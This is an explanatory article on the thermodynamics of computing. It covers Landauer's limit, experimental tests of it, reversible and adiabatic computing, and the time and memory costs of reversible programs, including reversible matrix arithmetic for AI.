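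A black hole with the mass of a billion Suns has a temperature of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁷ kelvin, already much colder than the sky. Gurses (2026), in *A technological capability scale for civilizations from the Kardashev and Barrow scales*, points out that a civilisation able to dump its heat into such a black hole could compute more with the same energy than one that radiates its heat into the present sky.

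Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019) made a more basic objection in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*. The entropy from erasing bits can go into anything that has not yet reached its maximum entropy, and today's universe is full of such things. Sandberg and colleagues had assumed that it must go into the background radiation. For example, an engine that runs on the heat flowing from a hot body to a cold one can erase bits and put their entropy into the cold one until both reach the same temperature. The number of bits it can erase equals the difference, measured in bits, between the two bodies' maximum entropy and their current entropy. The temperature of the sky doesn't affect that number, so there is no reason to wait for the sky to cool.

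Waiting becomes useful only once a civilisation controls all the matter it can reach and has brought it to a single temperature. Its only remaining resource is then the temperature difference between this matter and the colder sky. If it used this difference continually as the sky cooled, it would gain almost nothing after its first round of erasures. If it waited for the lowest temperature, it could perform a number of erasures inversely proportional to that temperature, as Sandberg and colleagues had argued. The reply therefore removes the reason for aliens to be inactive today, but saving energy for the cold future is still worthwhile.

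Bennett and colleagues added that even then a civilisation could postpone the wait by enclosing some of the background radiation in a large box and using it as a new place to put entropy. They warned that both sides' arguments might fail in the real universe, because both sides assumed the background could absorb unlimited heat, but any finite region contains a limited number of photons.

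## Why erasing information makes heat, and how reversible logic avoids it

How much a civilisation could compute in the far future depends on how many bits it has the energy to erase, because erasing a bit unavoidably uses energy. This is because the laws that govern atoms and light never turn two different states of an isolated system into the same state. Someone who knew the exact present state of everything in a sealed box could therefore, in principle, work out every earlier state.

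### From reversible physics to kT ln 2

Resetting a bit doesn't break this rule, even though 0 and 1 both become 0, because the value of a bit is only a small part of a machine's physical state. A wire can hold a 1 while its atoms vibrate in a huge number of different ways.

Suppose, to keep the numbers small, that a machine and its surroundings have 1,000 physical states in which the bit is 0 and another 1,000 in which it is 1. A reset has to take all 2,000 into states in which the bit is 0. No two of them can become the same, so there must be 2,000 different end states. Since the bit is 0 in all of them, they must differ in something else, such as the vibrations of the atoms. The reset therefore increases the number of states that everything apart from the bit can be in, from 1,000 for each value of the bit to 2,000.

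Doubling the number of possible states adds one bit of entropy, so the surroundings must absorb at least kT ln 2 of heat, the Landauer limit (2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules at 300 kelvin). Resetting a bit quickly releases more heat.

Frank (2019) gives the general version of this argument in *Physical Foundations of Landauer's Principle*. He divides a computer's total entropy into the uncertainty about its logical state and the uncertainty that would remain if someone learned that state. The total can't fall, so any entropy lost from the logical part must appear in the other part. He points out that the second law of thermodynamics also depends on distinct physical states never merging, because entropy could fall by itself if they did.

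An old puzzle leads to the same figure, kT ln 2. James Clerk Maxwell imagined a "demon" that sorts fast molecules from slow ones and so creates a temperature difference without doing any work. In Leo Szilard's simpler version, a box contains one molecule, and the demon slides a partition into the middle and notes which half the molecule is in. The molecule then pushes the partition to the far end, which takes heat from the surroundings and turns it into kT ln 2 of work. If the demon could repeat this forever without using any work, it would violate the second law. Charles Bennett, and independently Oliver Penrose, realised that the demon can make its observations without using work but has to clear its memory before the next round, and that erasing the one-bit note takes at least as much work as the molecule supplied.

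Koski and colleagues have since built a version of Szilard's engine, described in the review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles*. It used a single electron on two tiny metal islands at about 0.1 kelvin and extracted nearly kT ln 2 of work per bit.

### Which steps have to give off heat

The derivation sets a minimum heat release only for logical steps that merge states. The common claim that every step must release kT ln 2, which von Neumann once suggested, is therefore wrong. Flipping a bit merges no states, and neither does a Toffoli gate. A gate that replaces two equally likely input bits with their AND loses about 1.2 bits and must release at least 0.82 kT.

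Storing a bit doesn't have to release any heat either, as *Information Is Not Physical* (2026) points out. Writing one has to release at least kT ln 2 of heat only if it overwrites a value that the machine doesn't keep track of, which amounts to a reset.

Alexei Orlov and colleagues tested the difference in 2012 by moving electric charge gradually through a resistor. Frank reports that they lost much less energy than kT ln 2 when the transfer erased no information. The review *Landauer Bound in the Context of Minimal Physical Principles* gives a loss of 0.01 kT, about a seventieth of the Landauer limit, for a logically reversible operation on a bit that held 30 kT of energy.

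### Compute, copy, uncompute

Landauer knew that a machine could make any operation reversible by saving the unwanted bits instead of erasing them. He thought this only postponed the heat from erasing them, because the memory would eventually fill up. A machine that performed a billion operations per second and saved one bit from each would fill a terabyte in a little over two hours.

In 1973, Bennett proposed clearing the leftover bits by running the computation backwards. That would also undo the answer, so the machine first copies the answer into a blank part of its memory.

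A small circuit that works out whether three bits A, B and C are all 1 shows how this works. It has two scratch bits, S and T, and a bit for the answer, all of which start at 0. The copying step uses a *controlled-NOT* gate, which flips one bit if another is 1. Here are the steps when all three inputs are 1:

| Step | A | B | C | S | T | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
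| 1. Flip S if A and B are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2. Flip T if S and C are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3. Flip the answer if T is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4. Repeat step 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5. Repeat step 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each of these gates is its own inverse, so repeating steps 1 and 2 in the opposite order undoes them. This returns the scratch bits to 0 for all eight possible inputs, so the machine can reuse them. If all eight inputs were equally likely, erasing S and T separately would release at least 1.35 times the Landauer limit in heat.

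The inputs and the answer remain. When the answer is no longer needed, the machine can erase it or repeat all five steps, which flips the answer back to 0. So a program that keeps its inputs and takes a trillion steps to produce a 1,000-bit answer never has to erase more than those 1,000 bits. This method takes extra running time and memory.

### Random bits and copied bits

In 2005 the physicist Owen Maroney accepted all of this physics but argued that irreversible logic need not waste energy. Suppose a bit is random and nobody knows its value. A slow reset moves one bit of entropy into the surroundings, along with kT ln 2 of heat. Running the reset slowly in reverse makes the bit random again and draws the heat back out of the surroundings. The new value may differ from the old one, so the process is logically irreversible, but the total entropy is the same as at the start.

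Physicists already move entropy in both directions like this when they cool materials with magnets. When they gradually remove a magnetic field, the material's magnetic atoms start to point in random directions, which absorbs entropy from the heat around them. When they restore the field, the atoms line up and the entropy returns as heat.

Frank agrees that erasing a lone random bit needn't waste anything, as Bennett had already pointed out in *Notes on Landauer's Principle*. But he replies that computers hardly ever erase such bits. Nearly every bit in a computer is calculated from other bits, so it is *correlated* with them, meaning that knowing the others tells you something about it.

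His example starts with a random input bit and a second bit that is 0. A controlled-NOT copies the input into the second bit. Each bit on its own now looks random, but the pair can only be 00 or 11, so together they have just one bit of entropy. There are two ways to clear the copy:

- The machine can reset the copy without consulting the original, as an ordinary chip would. The copy's value goes into the surroundings, where thermal motion soon scrambles it, and nobody can match it with the original any more. The original still has one bit of entropy and the surroundings have gained another, so the total has risen from one bit to two.
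- The machine can apply the controlled-NOT again. The copy returns to 0, nothing goes into the surroundings, and the total stays at one bit.

Running the reset in reverse doesn't restore the lost information, because it produces a new random bit unrelated to the original. Frank therefore argues that the correlation is what is permanently lost, since it vanishes when the surroundings scramble the discarded bit. He calls the argument mathematically rigorous, but it depends on his definition of a thermal environment as one whose exact state nobody can track. An observer who could track every atom would see no increase in entropy.

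So the simple form of Landauer's principle needs a correction. Resetting a random bit always moves entropy out of it, but the energy is permanently wasted only if the bit was correlated with something else or if the heat is never recovered. Frank suggests that a program needing random numbers could use this exception by drawing them from heat, computing with them reversibly and then returning them, with almost no net increase in entropy.

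Other critics have argued that the entropy of information theory and the entropy of heat are separate ideas that happen to share a formula. Frank answers that a logical state is a group of physical states, so its probability is the sum of theirs. He adds that Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, built on Ludwig Boltzmann's work on heat, and that engineers rely on the connection whenever they calculate how much data a signal of a given power can carry. The counting argument involves only physical states, so it doesn't depend on a separate idea of information.

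### Operations that are reversible in practice

Landauer classed "set this bit to 1" as irreversible, because it gives 1 whether the bit was 0 or 1. But if the rest of the machine guarantees that the bit is 0 at that point, the operation only ever turns a 0 into a 1, and no states merge. Frank's *Generalized Reversible Computing* (2018) builds a theory on this observation. He proves that an operation with a definite result for each input avoids the heat required by Landauer's principle if, and only if, no two inputs that have some chance of occurring give the same result.

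The guarantee doesn't have to be perfect. If the bit is already 1 in one case out of a hundred, setting it to 1 loses an average of 0.08 bits, so the minimum heat is 8 per cent of the Landauer limit. This minimum falls towards zero as the exceptions become rarer. A real circuit would usually produce more heat in the exceptional cases, because it would also dissipate the unexpected signal's energy.

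Frank's example of a real device is a copying circuit with four transistors. The output wire and the supply line that drives it both start at 0. If the input becomes 1, the transistors connect the two, and the supply then rises gradually to 1, raising the output with it. If the input stays at 0, the output stays disconnected. The circuit wastes energy only if the input becomes 1 when the output is already 1, because charge then rushes from the output into the supply line as soon as they connect. A designer avoids this by making sure the output has always returned to 0 before they connect.

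A controlled-NOT gate could make the same copy and would be reversible for every possible input. But it would be much more complicated, because it would also have to flip an output that started at 1, which the copying circuit never needs to do. Frank found the same difference between the Toffoli gate and simpler circuits that only compute AND into a blank wire and later clear it. He thinks theorists made reversible hardware look harder than it is by insisting on gates that are reversible for all inputs.

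Frank's theory also explains an apparent violation of Landauer's principle. In 2016 Miquel López-Suárez and colleagues built a tiny mechanical OR gate, which outputs 1 if at least one of its inputs is 1. They reported that it could run on less than kT of energy and described it as irreversible. Frank accepts the measurement but disagrees that the gate is irreversible. In his theory, such a gate merges no states that can occur, because it starts with its output in a known position and leaves its inputs in place.

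### Measuring the heat from one bit

Nobody tested the principle directly for 50 years, partly because 3 × 10⁻²¹ joules is far too little heat to measure with a thermometer. Experimenters solved this by making a bit out of a single particle in water and calculating the heat from the particle's movements and the forces on it.

A team in Lyon published the first such test in 2012, and *Information and thermodynamics* (Bérut, Petrosyan and Ciliberto, 2015) describes it more fully. The team held a glass bead two micrometres wide with a laser that jumped between two spots 10,000 times a second. The bead could rest at either spot, the left for 0 and the right for 1. At full laser power, the energy barrier between the spots was more than 8 kT, and the bead would have taken about 3,000 seconds to cross it by chance.

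To erase the bit, the team lowered the barrier to 2.2 kT over one second. They then moved the water cell so that the water dragged the bead towards the left with steadily increasing force, stopped the cell, and raised the barrier again. They repeated this a few hundred times for each choice of settings, with the bead starting on each side equally often.

Slower erasures released less heat. According to the team's fitted curve, a push lasting ten seconds released about 1.5 kT on average, and an infinitely slow one would release 0.72 kT, compared with the Landauer limit of 0.693 kT. The limit applies only to the average. In some runs the bead released less heat than the limit or even absorbed heat, because random collisions with water molecules happened to push it in the intended direction.

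The procedure failed in up to about 5 per cent of runs at the settings used for the fit, and the team averaged the heat only over the successful ones. They didn't measure the heat from changing the barrier, which they estimated from simulations at about a tenth of the limit.

Jun, Gavrilov and Bechhoefer (2014), in *High-precision test of Landauer's principle in a feedback trap*, avoided the failures with a higher barrier. Every 10 milliseconds, a camera located a fluorescent particle 200 nanometres wide, and a computer applied the electric force that a landscape with two valleys separated by a barrier of 13 kT would have exerted on it. Because the landscape was imaginary, the team could give it any shape.

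They erased the bit by lowering the barrier, tilting the landscape to the right, raising the barrier and removing the tilt. Extrapolated to infinitely slow cycles, the average work was 0.71 ± 0.03 kT. When they repeated the experiment without the tilt, the particle was equally likely to end up on either side, and the work dropped to 0.05 ± 0.03 kT. The particle's old value was lost here too, but a new random value replaced it, so the number of possible states never fell. This is the lone random bit in Maroney's objection, and the measurement agrees with Frank and Bennett's view that randomising it again takes almost no work.

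Similar tests on other kinds of memory have approached the limit. *Information Is Not Physical* reports that the heat from erasing nanomagnetic bits approaches kT ln 2 when the erasure is very slow. Other groups have used superconducting circuits and single-molecule magnets. Frank cites a 2018 experiment by Yan and colleagues that confirmed the principle for a single trapped ion (a charged atom). Such experiments test a general form of the principle, set out in *Verification of Information Thermodynamics in a Trapped Ion System*, that the heat must be at least the temperature times the entropy removed from the system, however many states the system has.

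Erasing a bit can release less than kT ln 2 of heat if one of its two states has more room than the other. *Landauer Principle and Thermodynamics of Computation* (2025) reviews an experiment that stored a bit as a particle's position in either a wide or a narrow energy valley. Moving the particle into the wide valley gives it more possible positions, so some of the entropy stays in the memory and less has to leave as heat. Resetting the bit to the narrow valley would release correspondingly more heat.

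### The superconducting vortex

The particle tests took seconds per bit, so we can learn little from them about practical memory. Fridman, Keren and colleagues studied a much faster bit in *Approaching Landauer's limit in a single superconducting vortex memory bit* (2026). They cooled a strip of niobium 55 nanometres thick to 4.2 kelvin, where it superconducts, and trapped a single *vortex* in it, a tiny whirlpool of current around a thin line of magnetic field. Flaws in the metal hold a vortex in place, and the team looked for spots where it could sit in either of two positions a few nanometres apart.

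An alternating current pushed the vortex back and forth while a magnetic sensor 300 nanometres above the strip tracked its movement to within about 0.3 nanometres. A vortex that stays in one position follows the push almost exactly, and the team could detect no energy loss. A vortex that jumps between the two positions lags behind the push, and the energy it loses can be calculated from the size of the lag.

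For one pair of positions, the loss was as low as four times the Landauer limit per cycle. But in a full cycle the vortex jumps twice, there and back, and always starts from a known side. An erasure needs at most one jump, and half the time it needs none because the random bit is already in the right position. The team therefore simulated an erasure with the same model that had reproduced their measurements. At 150,000 cycles per second, the simulated erasure dissipated about five times the limit, which is the figure news reports gave.

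The experiment didn't erase any bits, so the factor of five depends on the simulation. The model is well supported because it matched the measured movement and loss over a wide range of forces and frequencies. Fridman and colleagues estimate that such a memory could run at up to 250 million cycles per second while losing about ten times the limit.

At low frequencies, the measured loss fell below the Landauer limit. There, the vortex was jumping between its positions on its own thousands of times per second, so it couldn't store information. In the simulation, pushing the vortex to one side released entropy into the metal, and letting it wander again drew that entropy back out, as Maroney's objection describes.

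Five times the limit at 4.2 kelvin is only 2 × 10⁻²² joules, less than a tenth of the Landauer limit at room temperature, but a refrigerator has to pump that heat out. Amir (2026), in *'Remarkably close to the minimum permitted by physics'*, notes that cooling greatly reduces the claimed million-fold advantage over today's chips. Even a perfect refrigerator would release about 71 times as much heat into a room at 300 kelvin as it removed from the niobium. The total is 1.4 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, exactly five times the room-temperature limit. Cooling a memory doesn't get around the limit, because the entropy still has to end up in the warm room.

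### Does every step cost something after all?

The philosopher of science John Norton has argued that Landauer's principle understates how much heat computing must produce. In a 2013 paper, he claimed that random thermal motion would disrupt any molecular-scale machine that ran close to reversibly. In his view, the machine has to create entropy to make sure a step finishes and doesn't slip back, even if the step erases nothing. If so, reversible logic would avoid the heat from erasing information but not the heat from driving the machine forward.

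Single-particle experiments don't settle this. Jun and colleagues' figure of 0.05 kT covers only the work done on the particle. They deliberately left out the camera, computer and electrodes, which used far more energy and kept the steps in the right order.

Frank has answered similar doubts by arguing that physics itself is a reversible computation, since it turns the old state of the universe into the new one without losing information. He concludes that nobody is likely to prove reversible computing impossible. But his argument depends on an observer who can follow every detail, while Norton's point is about machines in surroundings that nobody can follow in that detail.

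Another of Frank's observations is a better answer to Norton. A single slow change can in principle carry a whole network of logic gates from its old state to its new one. One mechanism could then drive a billion gates at once, and even if it had to create some entropy to make sure each step finished, each gate's share would be tiny. The mechanism would still have to recover nearly all the energy it passed to the gates and took back.

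## The extra time and memory that reversible programs need

A reversible program can avoid erasing its intermediate results by uncomputing them, but it has to store them until it runs backward and clears them. An ordinary program reuses the same memory. If it runs for a trillion steps in one gigabyte, a reversible version that saves one bit per step needs another 125 gigabytes for its history and takes twice as long. For longer programs, the reversible version still takes only twice as long, but its history grows in proportion to the number of steps.

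### Bennett's checkpoint method

In 1989 Bennett found a way to use far less memory. The machine divides the program into segments. It computes each segment in turn, copies the whole contents of its working memory, then uncomputes the segment. The copy is a *checkpoint* from which the next segment starts. Each segment is short enough that its history takes up about as much room as a checkpoint.

The checkpoints accumulate in memory instead. To clear one, the machine must recompute it from the previous one and cancel the two copies against each other. It can therefore create or clear checkpoint 5, for example, only while it holds checkpoint 4.

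Bennett suggested treating this as a game with markers on a row of numbered squares. A player may place or remove a marker on a square only if the square before it has one. Square 0 stands for the program's input and always has a marker. The aim is to finish with a marker on the last square and none in between, and each move stands for one run of a segment.

With eight segments, the quickest way is to place markers on squares 1 to 8 in order and then remove the ones on squares 7 back to 1. This takes 8 + 7 = 15 runs, and all eight markers are on the board at once.

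A player with only four markers has to clear some of them along the way. Reaching square 4 takes nine runs:

| Run | Move | Squares with markers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Place on 1 | 1 |
| 2 | Place on 2 | 1, 2 |
| 3 | Remove from 1 | 2 |
| 4 | Place on 3 | 2, 3 |
| 5 | Place on 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| 6 | Remove from 3 | 2, 4 |
| 7 | Place on 1 | 1, 2, 4 |
| 8 | Remove from 2 | 1, 4 |
| 9 | Remove from 1 | 4 |

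The player then makes the same moves four squares further on, which takes nine more runs and puts a marker on square 8. Nine final runs undo the moves in the table, which removes the marker from square 4. The whole process takes 27 runs and never uses more than four markers at once. Ming Li and Paul Vitányi proved that four is the minimum, because three markers can't get past square 7. Each doubling of the number of squares requires one more marker.

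Bennett's general method advances k stretches at a time instead of two, and repeats this at n levels. It covers kⁿ segments in (2k − 1)ⁿ runs and holds at most n(k − 1) checkpoints besides the final one. For a program of about a million segments (2²⁰), the formula gives these choices:

| Stretches (k) | Levels (n) | Most checkpoints held | Runs per segment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20 | 21 | 3,325 |
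| 32 | 4 | 125 | 15 |
| 1,024 | 2 | 2,047 | 4 |
| 1,048,576 | 1 | 1,048,576 | 2 |

Each run includes its own backward pass, so the program slows down by about twice the figure in the last column.

If the ordinary program takes time T and memory S, Bennett's method takes time proportional to T¹⁺ᵋ and memory proportional to S log T. The designer can choose any ε above zero, but a smaller ε multiplies the memory by a larger constant. With k = 2, the time grows as T to the power 1.585. A machine with S bits can't run for more than about 2ˢ steps without repeating a state, so log T is at most about S, and the memory grows no faster than S².

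The machine can also break the rule and erase a checkpoint, which releases heat for S bits. In the eight-segment game, erasing the marker on square 4 at the end would save nine of the 27 runs. *Reversible Simulation of Irreversible Computation by Pebble Games* studies this tradeoff and argues that Bennett's method is limited more by memory than by time, so a few erasures are most useful for saving memory.

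### Whether a better method could exist

Li and Vitányi conjectured that every reversible simulation of an ordinary program has to follow the rules of the marker game. Lange, McKenzie and Tapp disproved this in *Reversible space equals deterministic space* (1997) with a method that needs at most a constant factor more memory than the original program.

Their method uses a map of all the states the original machine could be in. Each state leads to one next state, but several states may lead to the same one, so the map branches like a tree. A reversible machine can walk around the tree the way someone can get out of a maze by keeping one hand on the wall. Each step of the walk determines both the next step and the previous one, so the machine only needs to store its current position. But the walk also covers branches that the original program never visits, and their number can grow exponentially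 with the memory, since even a hundred bits have about 10³⁰ possible states.

Buhrman, Tromp and Vitányi combined the two methods in *Time and Space Bounds for Reversible Simulation*. They placed checkpoints as Bennett did but used the maze walk to get from one to the next, so they didn't need to record a history between checkpoints. Changing the number of checkpoints trades time against memory, and some choices take both less than exponential time and less than S² memory.

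They also proved that some extra memory is unavoidable. A reversible machine must be in a different state at every step of every run, or it couldn't tell which state came before. With n-bit inputs and T steps, that requires 2ⁿ × T states, or at least n + log₂ T bits. A trillion steps add only 40 bits, so this bound doesn't settle whether some method could keep both time and memory close to those of the original program.

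The strongest evidence that none can comes from *Relativized Separation of Reversible and Irreversible Space-Time Complexity Classes* (Frank and Ammer, 2017), which presents a result they found in 1997. They invented a problem in which a machine must follow a chain of random strings, each S bits long. The only way to find the next string is to ask an *oracle*, an imaginary device that answers in one step. An ordinary machine overwrites each string with the next, so it needs memory for only one or two. A reversible machine can clear a string only if it has the previous one, so it has to play the marker game. If it runs in time proportional to T, it needs memory that grows at least as fast as S log(T/S).

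So no general method of making programs reversible can match the original programs in both time and memory if it has to work for programs that use such an oracle. Frank and Ammer acknowledged that the oracle is unrealistic, because it does in one step what would take a real computer a very long time. A real program might contain a shortcut that the oracle hides. They also proved a version without an oracle, but it leaves the machine's input out of the memory count, and they did not find it very compelling.

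Their best candidate for a real example is a *one-way function*, which is easy to compute but hard to run backwards, such as the functions used in cryptography. They conjectured that Bennett's method gives the lowest possible product of time and memory for a program that applies one repeatedly.

### Programs that are cheap to reverse

Those limits apply to methods that must work for any program. Many programs can avoid most of the extra time and memory, because some ways of overwriting a number lose no information. If a program replaces a with a + b and keeps b, it can recover the old a by subtracting b. Swapping two numbers is also reversible.

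Thomsen's *Design of Reversible Computing Systems* (2012) presents circuits for addition, for multiplication by a constant and for a step in video compression, none of which leave unwanted bits behind. Thomsen only partly solved the problem of multiplying two arbitrary numbers this way.

In *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016), Demaine, Lynch and colleagues worked out how many bits standard algorithms erase and what it would take to avoid erasing them. A reversible program can explore a network outwards from a starting point using at most a constant factor more time and memory than an ordinary program. The same is true of adding items to several common data structures.

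Finding the shortest route between every pair of towns on a map is much harder to reverse. The usual method, the Floyd–Warshall algorithm, stores one distance for each pair and replaces it whenever it finds a shorter route. For 1,000 towns, it needs memory for about a million numbers, but the reversible version needs about a billion. A different algorithm, based on a form of matrix multiplication, needs only about ten times the memory to be fully reversible. With no extra memory, it can still cut the number of bits it erases by a factor of about 1,000.

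Demaine and colleagues consider the general conversion methods too expensive, especially on machines with limited memory.

### Matrix multiplication and AI

Most of the arithmetic in AI consists of multiplying matrices, which are tables of numbers. To calculate each number in the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, a chip multiplies 1,000 pairs of numbers and adds each product to a running total. The whole calculation takes a billion multiplications and a billion additions, but the result contains only a million numbers. A direct use of Bennett's method would save every intermediate total.

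A reversible program that multiplies two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices needs to save almost none of its intermediate values. If the input matrices stay in memory, the machine can recompute any product and subtract it from the total to recover the previous total. After adding a product to the total, it can also run the multiplication backwards to clear the product from memory. It therefore does each multiplication twice and keeps only the two million input numbers and the million results.

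Rounding complicates this because computers usually store numbers to a fixed number of digits and drop the rest after each addition, so the previous total can't be recovered exactly. In *Towards energy-efficient scientific computing*, Dwarka (2026) stores each value as two numbers, the rounded value and what the rounding removed. This doubles the memory and, on an ordinary chip, takes about six times as much arithmetic if the chip has a combined multiply-and-add instruction, or about 24 times as much if it doesn't.

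A pair has a fixed number of digits, so a sum that needs more digits loses some, though Dwarka maintains that the pairs keep every rounding bit. In tests, running the calculations forwards and then backwards restored the starting values to machine precision, which does not mean that every bit was recovered.

Whole numbers avoid the rounding problem. *An Efficient Reversible Algorithm for Linear Regression* (Demaine, Lynch and Sun, 2021) describes reversible methods that use exact arithmetic to multiply and invert matrices and fit a line to data, within a constant factor of the time and memory of ordinary methods. This suits AI models, which often run on 8-bit whole numbers. The product of two such numbers fits in 16 bits and the sum of a thousand products fits in 26, so a 32-bit total can hold it without rounding.

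Matrix multiplication also suits partial reversibility. If the machine erased the million results when it no longer needed them, it would erase one number for every thousand multiplications. It could avoid even those erasures by treating the layers of a neural network as the segments in Bennett's game. A 64-layer network would take 127 layer runs if the machine kept every layer's output, or 225 if it kept at most 15 outputs at once.

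Some neural networks have layers that need no checkpoints. One design splits a layer's input into halves, A and B. It adds some function of B to A, then adds some function of the new A to B. Subtracting the same amounts in the opposite order restores the input, even if the functions are irreversible. *Differentiate Everything with a Reversible Embeded Domain-Specific Language* (2020) describes another design, in which the network multiplies its internal state by a matrix built from rotations and can undo each rotation by rotating back.

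Developers use these designs to save memory during training, when calculating how to adjust the network requires the earlier states again. The designs don't prevent the heat from erasing bits on an ordinary chip, because its circuits still overwrite bits at almost every step.

Dwarka estimates that reversible matrix arithmetic could use 1,000 to 10,000 times less energy, even after counting the extra operations. The estimate covers only arithmetic and comes from a model that assumes the circuits can recover most of their energy. Reversible circuits for multiplication are still at an early stage.

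### When the overhead pays

Frank and Ammer define a machine's *power premium* as the lifetime cost of its power and cooling divided by the cost of its hardware. Reversible circuits lose less energy per operation when they run more slowly, so a tenfold energy saving requires about ten times as many devices to do the same work in the same time. Uncomputing adds to both the hardware cost and the power and cooling cost.

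Suppose that the hardware costs one unit, power and cooling cost 100, and the reversible program needs three times as many operations. With circuits that run ten times more slowly, the hardware costs 30 units and the energy 30, for a total of 60 instead of 101. If power and cooling cost only four units, the best choice is to run at half speed, and the total rises from five units to 12. A program with a threefold overhead can therefore lower the total cost, but only if energy is expensive enough compared with hardware.

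Frank and Ammer wrote that the ratio had never been much above one for ordinary computers, and at that level slowing down saves nothing. They expected the ratio to rise if hardware kept getting cheaper after the energy per operation had stopped falling. It could already be high in spacecraft, where solar panels and radiators are expensive to launch.

Producing less heat can also make a machine faster, because engineers can pack its parts more closely. *Engines of Parsimony* (Earley, 2020) calculates how many steps per second a machine can sustain as it grows. An ordinary computer is limited by the heat its surface can shed, so its speed grows in proportion to its surface area. A reversible computer's speed can grow as the square root of the product of its surface area and volume. If a spherical computer becomes 100 times wider, its speed can therefore increase 100,000-fold if it is reversible,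 compared with 10,000-fold if it is ordinary.

Earley, who later co-founded Vaire Computing, counts every step, including those spent on uncomputing. Since the advantage grows as the square root of the width, a program that takes twice as many steps needs a machine four times as wide to break even. This requirement is fixed for matrix multiplication, but for a program that needs Bennett's full method, the overhead grows with the length of the run, and so does the machine size needed to overcome it.

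*Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014) objects that conventional chips lose 30 to 60 per cent of their energy in wires and in the repeaters that boost signals along them. Moving a bit along a wire is already logically reversible, so changing the logic gates would not reduce this loss. This is a good argument against running reversible programs on conventional chips, but a weaker one against circuits designed to recover energy, because they can also recover the charge on the wires.

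## How running more slowly reduces heat

A circuit that recovers the charge on its wires has to charge and discharge each wire slowly, so that little of the energy turns into heat and most of it returns to the supply. Engineers call this *adiabatic switching*.

### Charging a wire gradually

A conventional gate charges a wire by connecting it to a supply at a fixed voltage V. A wire of capacitance C takes in a charge of CV, which the supply delivers at the full voltage, using an energy of CV². The charged wire stores only ½CV², and the other half becomes heat. This heat doesn't depend on the resistance, so transistors with lower resistance only release it sooner. When the gate later connects the wire to ground, the stored half becomes heat too.

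The circuit loses energy as heat because charge drops through a voltage difference. When the gate first connects the wire, the supply is at V and the wire is at 0, so the first electrons drop through the full voltage. The last ones drop through almost none, and the average drop is half of V. An adiabatic circuit uses a supply whose voltage rises gradually from 0 to V, so the wire's voltage follows just behind it.

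If the rise takes a time T, the current is CV/T. A current I through a resistance R gives off heat at the rate I²R, so the total is

I²RT = (CV)²R/T = (2RC/T) × ½CV²

Charging a wire with a voltage ramp of duration T gives off the conventional heat multiplied by 2RC/T. RC is the circuit's resistance times its capacitance, and is roughly the time the wire takes to charge if nothing slows it down. If RC is 1 picosecond and the ramp lasts 100 picoseconds, the circuit gives off 2 per cent of the conventional heat. The wire lags behind the supply by 1 per cent of the full voltage, so the charge drops through that difference instead of an average of 50 per cent. Ramping the supply back down returns the stored energy and gives off another 2 per cent.

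The formula assumes a steady current. Frank notes in his thesis that a steadily rising voltage produces a very nearly steady current if the ramp lasts much longer than RC. As the ramp gets shorter, the heat approaches the conventional loss, reaching 74 per cent of it when the ramp lasts RC. Frank dislikes the word "adiabatic", which literally means "without flow of heat", but he kept it because everyone else used it.

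*Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16 nm FinFET* (Łukowski, Pyrzowski and Todri-Sanial, 2026) gives two rules for such circuits. A transistor must never turn on while there is a voltage across it, or turn off while current is flowing through it. Breaking either rule causes a loss that longer ramps don't reduce.

Frank points out that the first rule, which forbids connecting wires at different voltages, prevents the circuit from discarding information. The circuit could discard a bit only by making such a connection. Slow charging can therefore reduce the heat towards zero only if the logic is reversible. The supply also has to recover the energy the circuit returns, for example by storing it in a coil. Otherwise that energy would be lost in the supply instead of the circuit.

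### More devices at a lower speed

Halving the speed of an adiabatic device halves the heat each operation produces. The device also performs half as many operations per second, so it gives off a quarter as much heat per second. Two devices at half speed therefore do the same work as one at full speed and give off half as much heat. With conventional devices at a fixed voltage, the total heat would stay the same.

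Extra devices can also provide more speed for the same cooling. Four devices at half speed give off as much heat as one at full speed but do twice the work. For a fixed heat output, total speed grows with the square root of the number of devices, so a hundred times as many devices make the machine ten times faster. This requires a problem that many devices can work on at once.

### Leakage and the best speed

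A transistor leaks a small current even when it is off. This leakage gives off heat all the time, so slower operations each produce more leakage heat. Frank explains that thermal motion limits how well a transistor can block current. At room temperature, each additional 60 millivolts of supply voltage can increase the ratio of its on-current to its off-current at most tenfold.

As an example, suppose that RC is 1 picosecond and that the transistor conducts a million times better when on than when off. Counting only the leakage during the ramp, the heat as a percentage of the conventional loss is:

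| Ramp time | From resistance | From leakage | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 picoseconds | 2% | 0.02% | 2.02% |
| 1 nanosecond | 0.2% | 0.2% | 0.4% |
| 10 nanoseconds | 0.02% | 2% | 2.02% |
| 100 nanoseconds | 0.002% | 20% | 20% |

Total heat is lowest when resistance and leakage contribute equally. Making the ramp ten times longer than the length that gives this minimum raises the heat as much as making it ten times shorter. A transistor that leaked 100 times less would reduce the minimum heat only tenfold, and the circuit would have to run ten times more slowly to reach that minimum. Real devices also leak between ramps, so their best speed is higher than this example suggests.

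Łukowski and colleagues found this effect when they simulated adiabatic gates made with a 16-nanometre manufacturing process. Transistors that turn on at a lower voltage lose less energy in switching but leak more. They used less energy than standard transistors at high clock frequencies, but more below a threshold between 10 and 100 megahertz that depended on the supply voltage.

### From one device to a whole machine

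Heat from inside a machine has to leave through its surface. The surface also limits how much heat coolant can remove, because coolant must pass through it, flows at a limited speed and can carry only a certain amount of heat per litre. Frank's thesis uses this limit to compare how fast reversible and irreversible machines can run as they grow.

If an irreversible machine is a cube with sides of length L, its speed can grow only as fast as its surface area, or L². Its volume grows faster, so a large machine can keep only a thin outer layer active.

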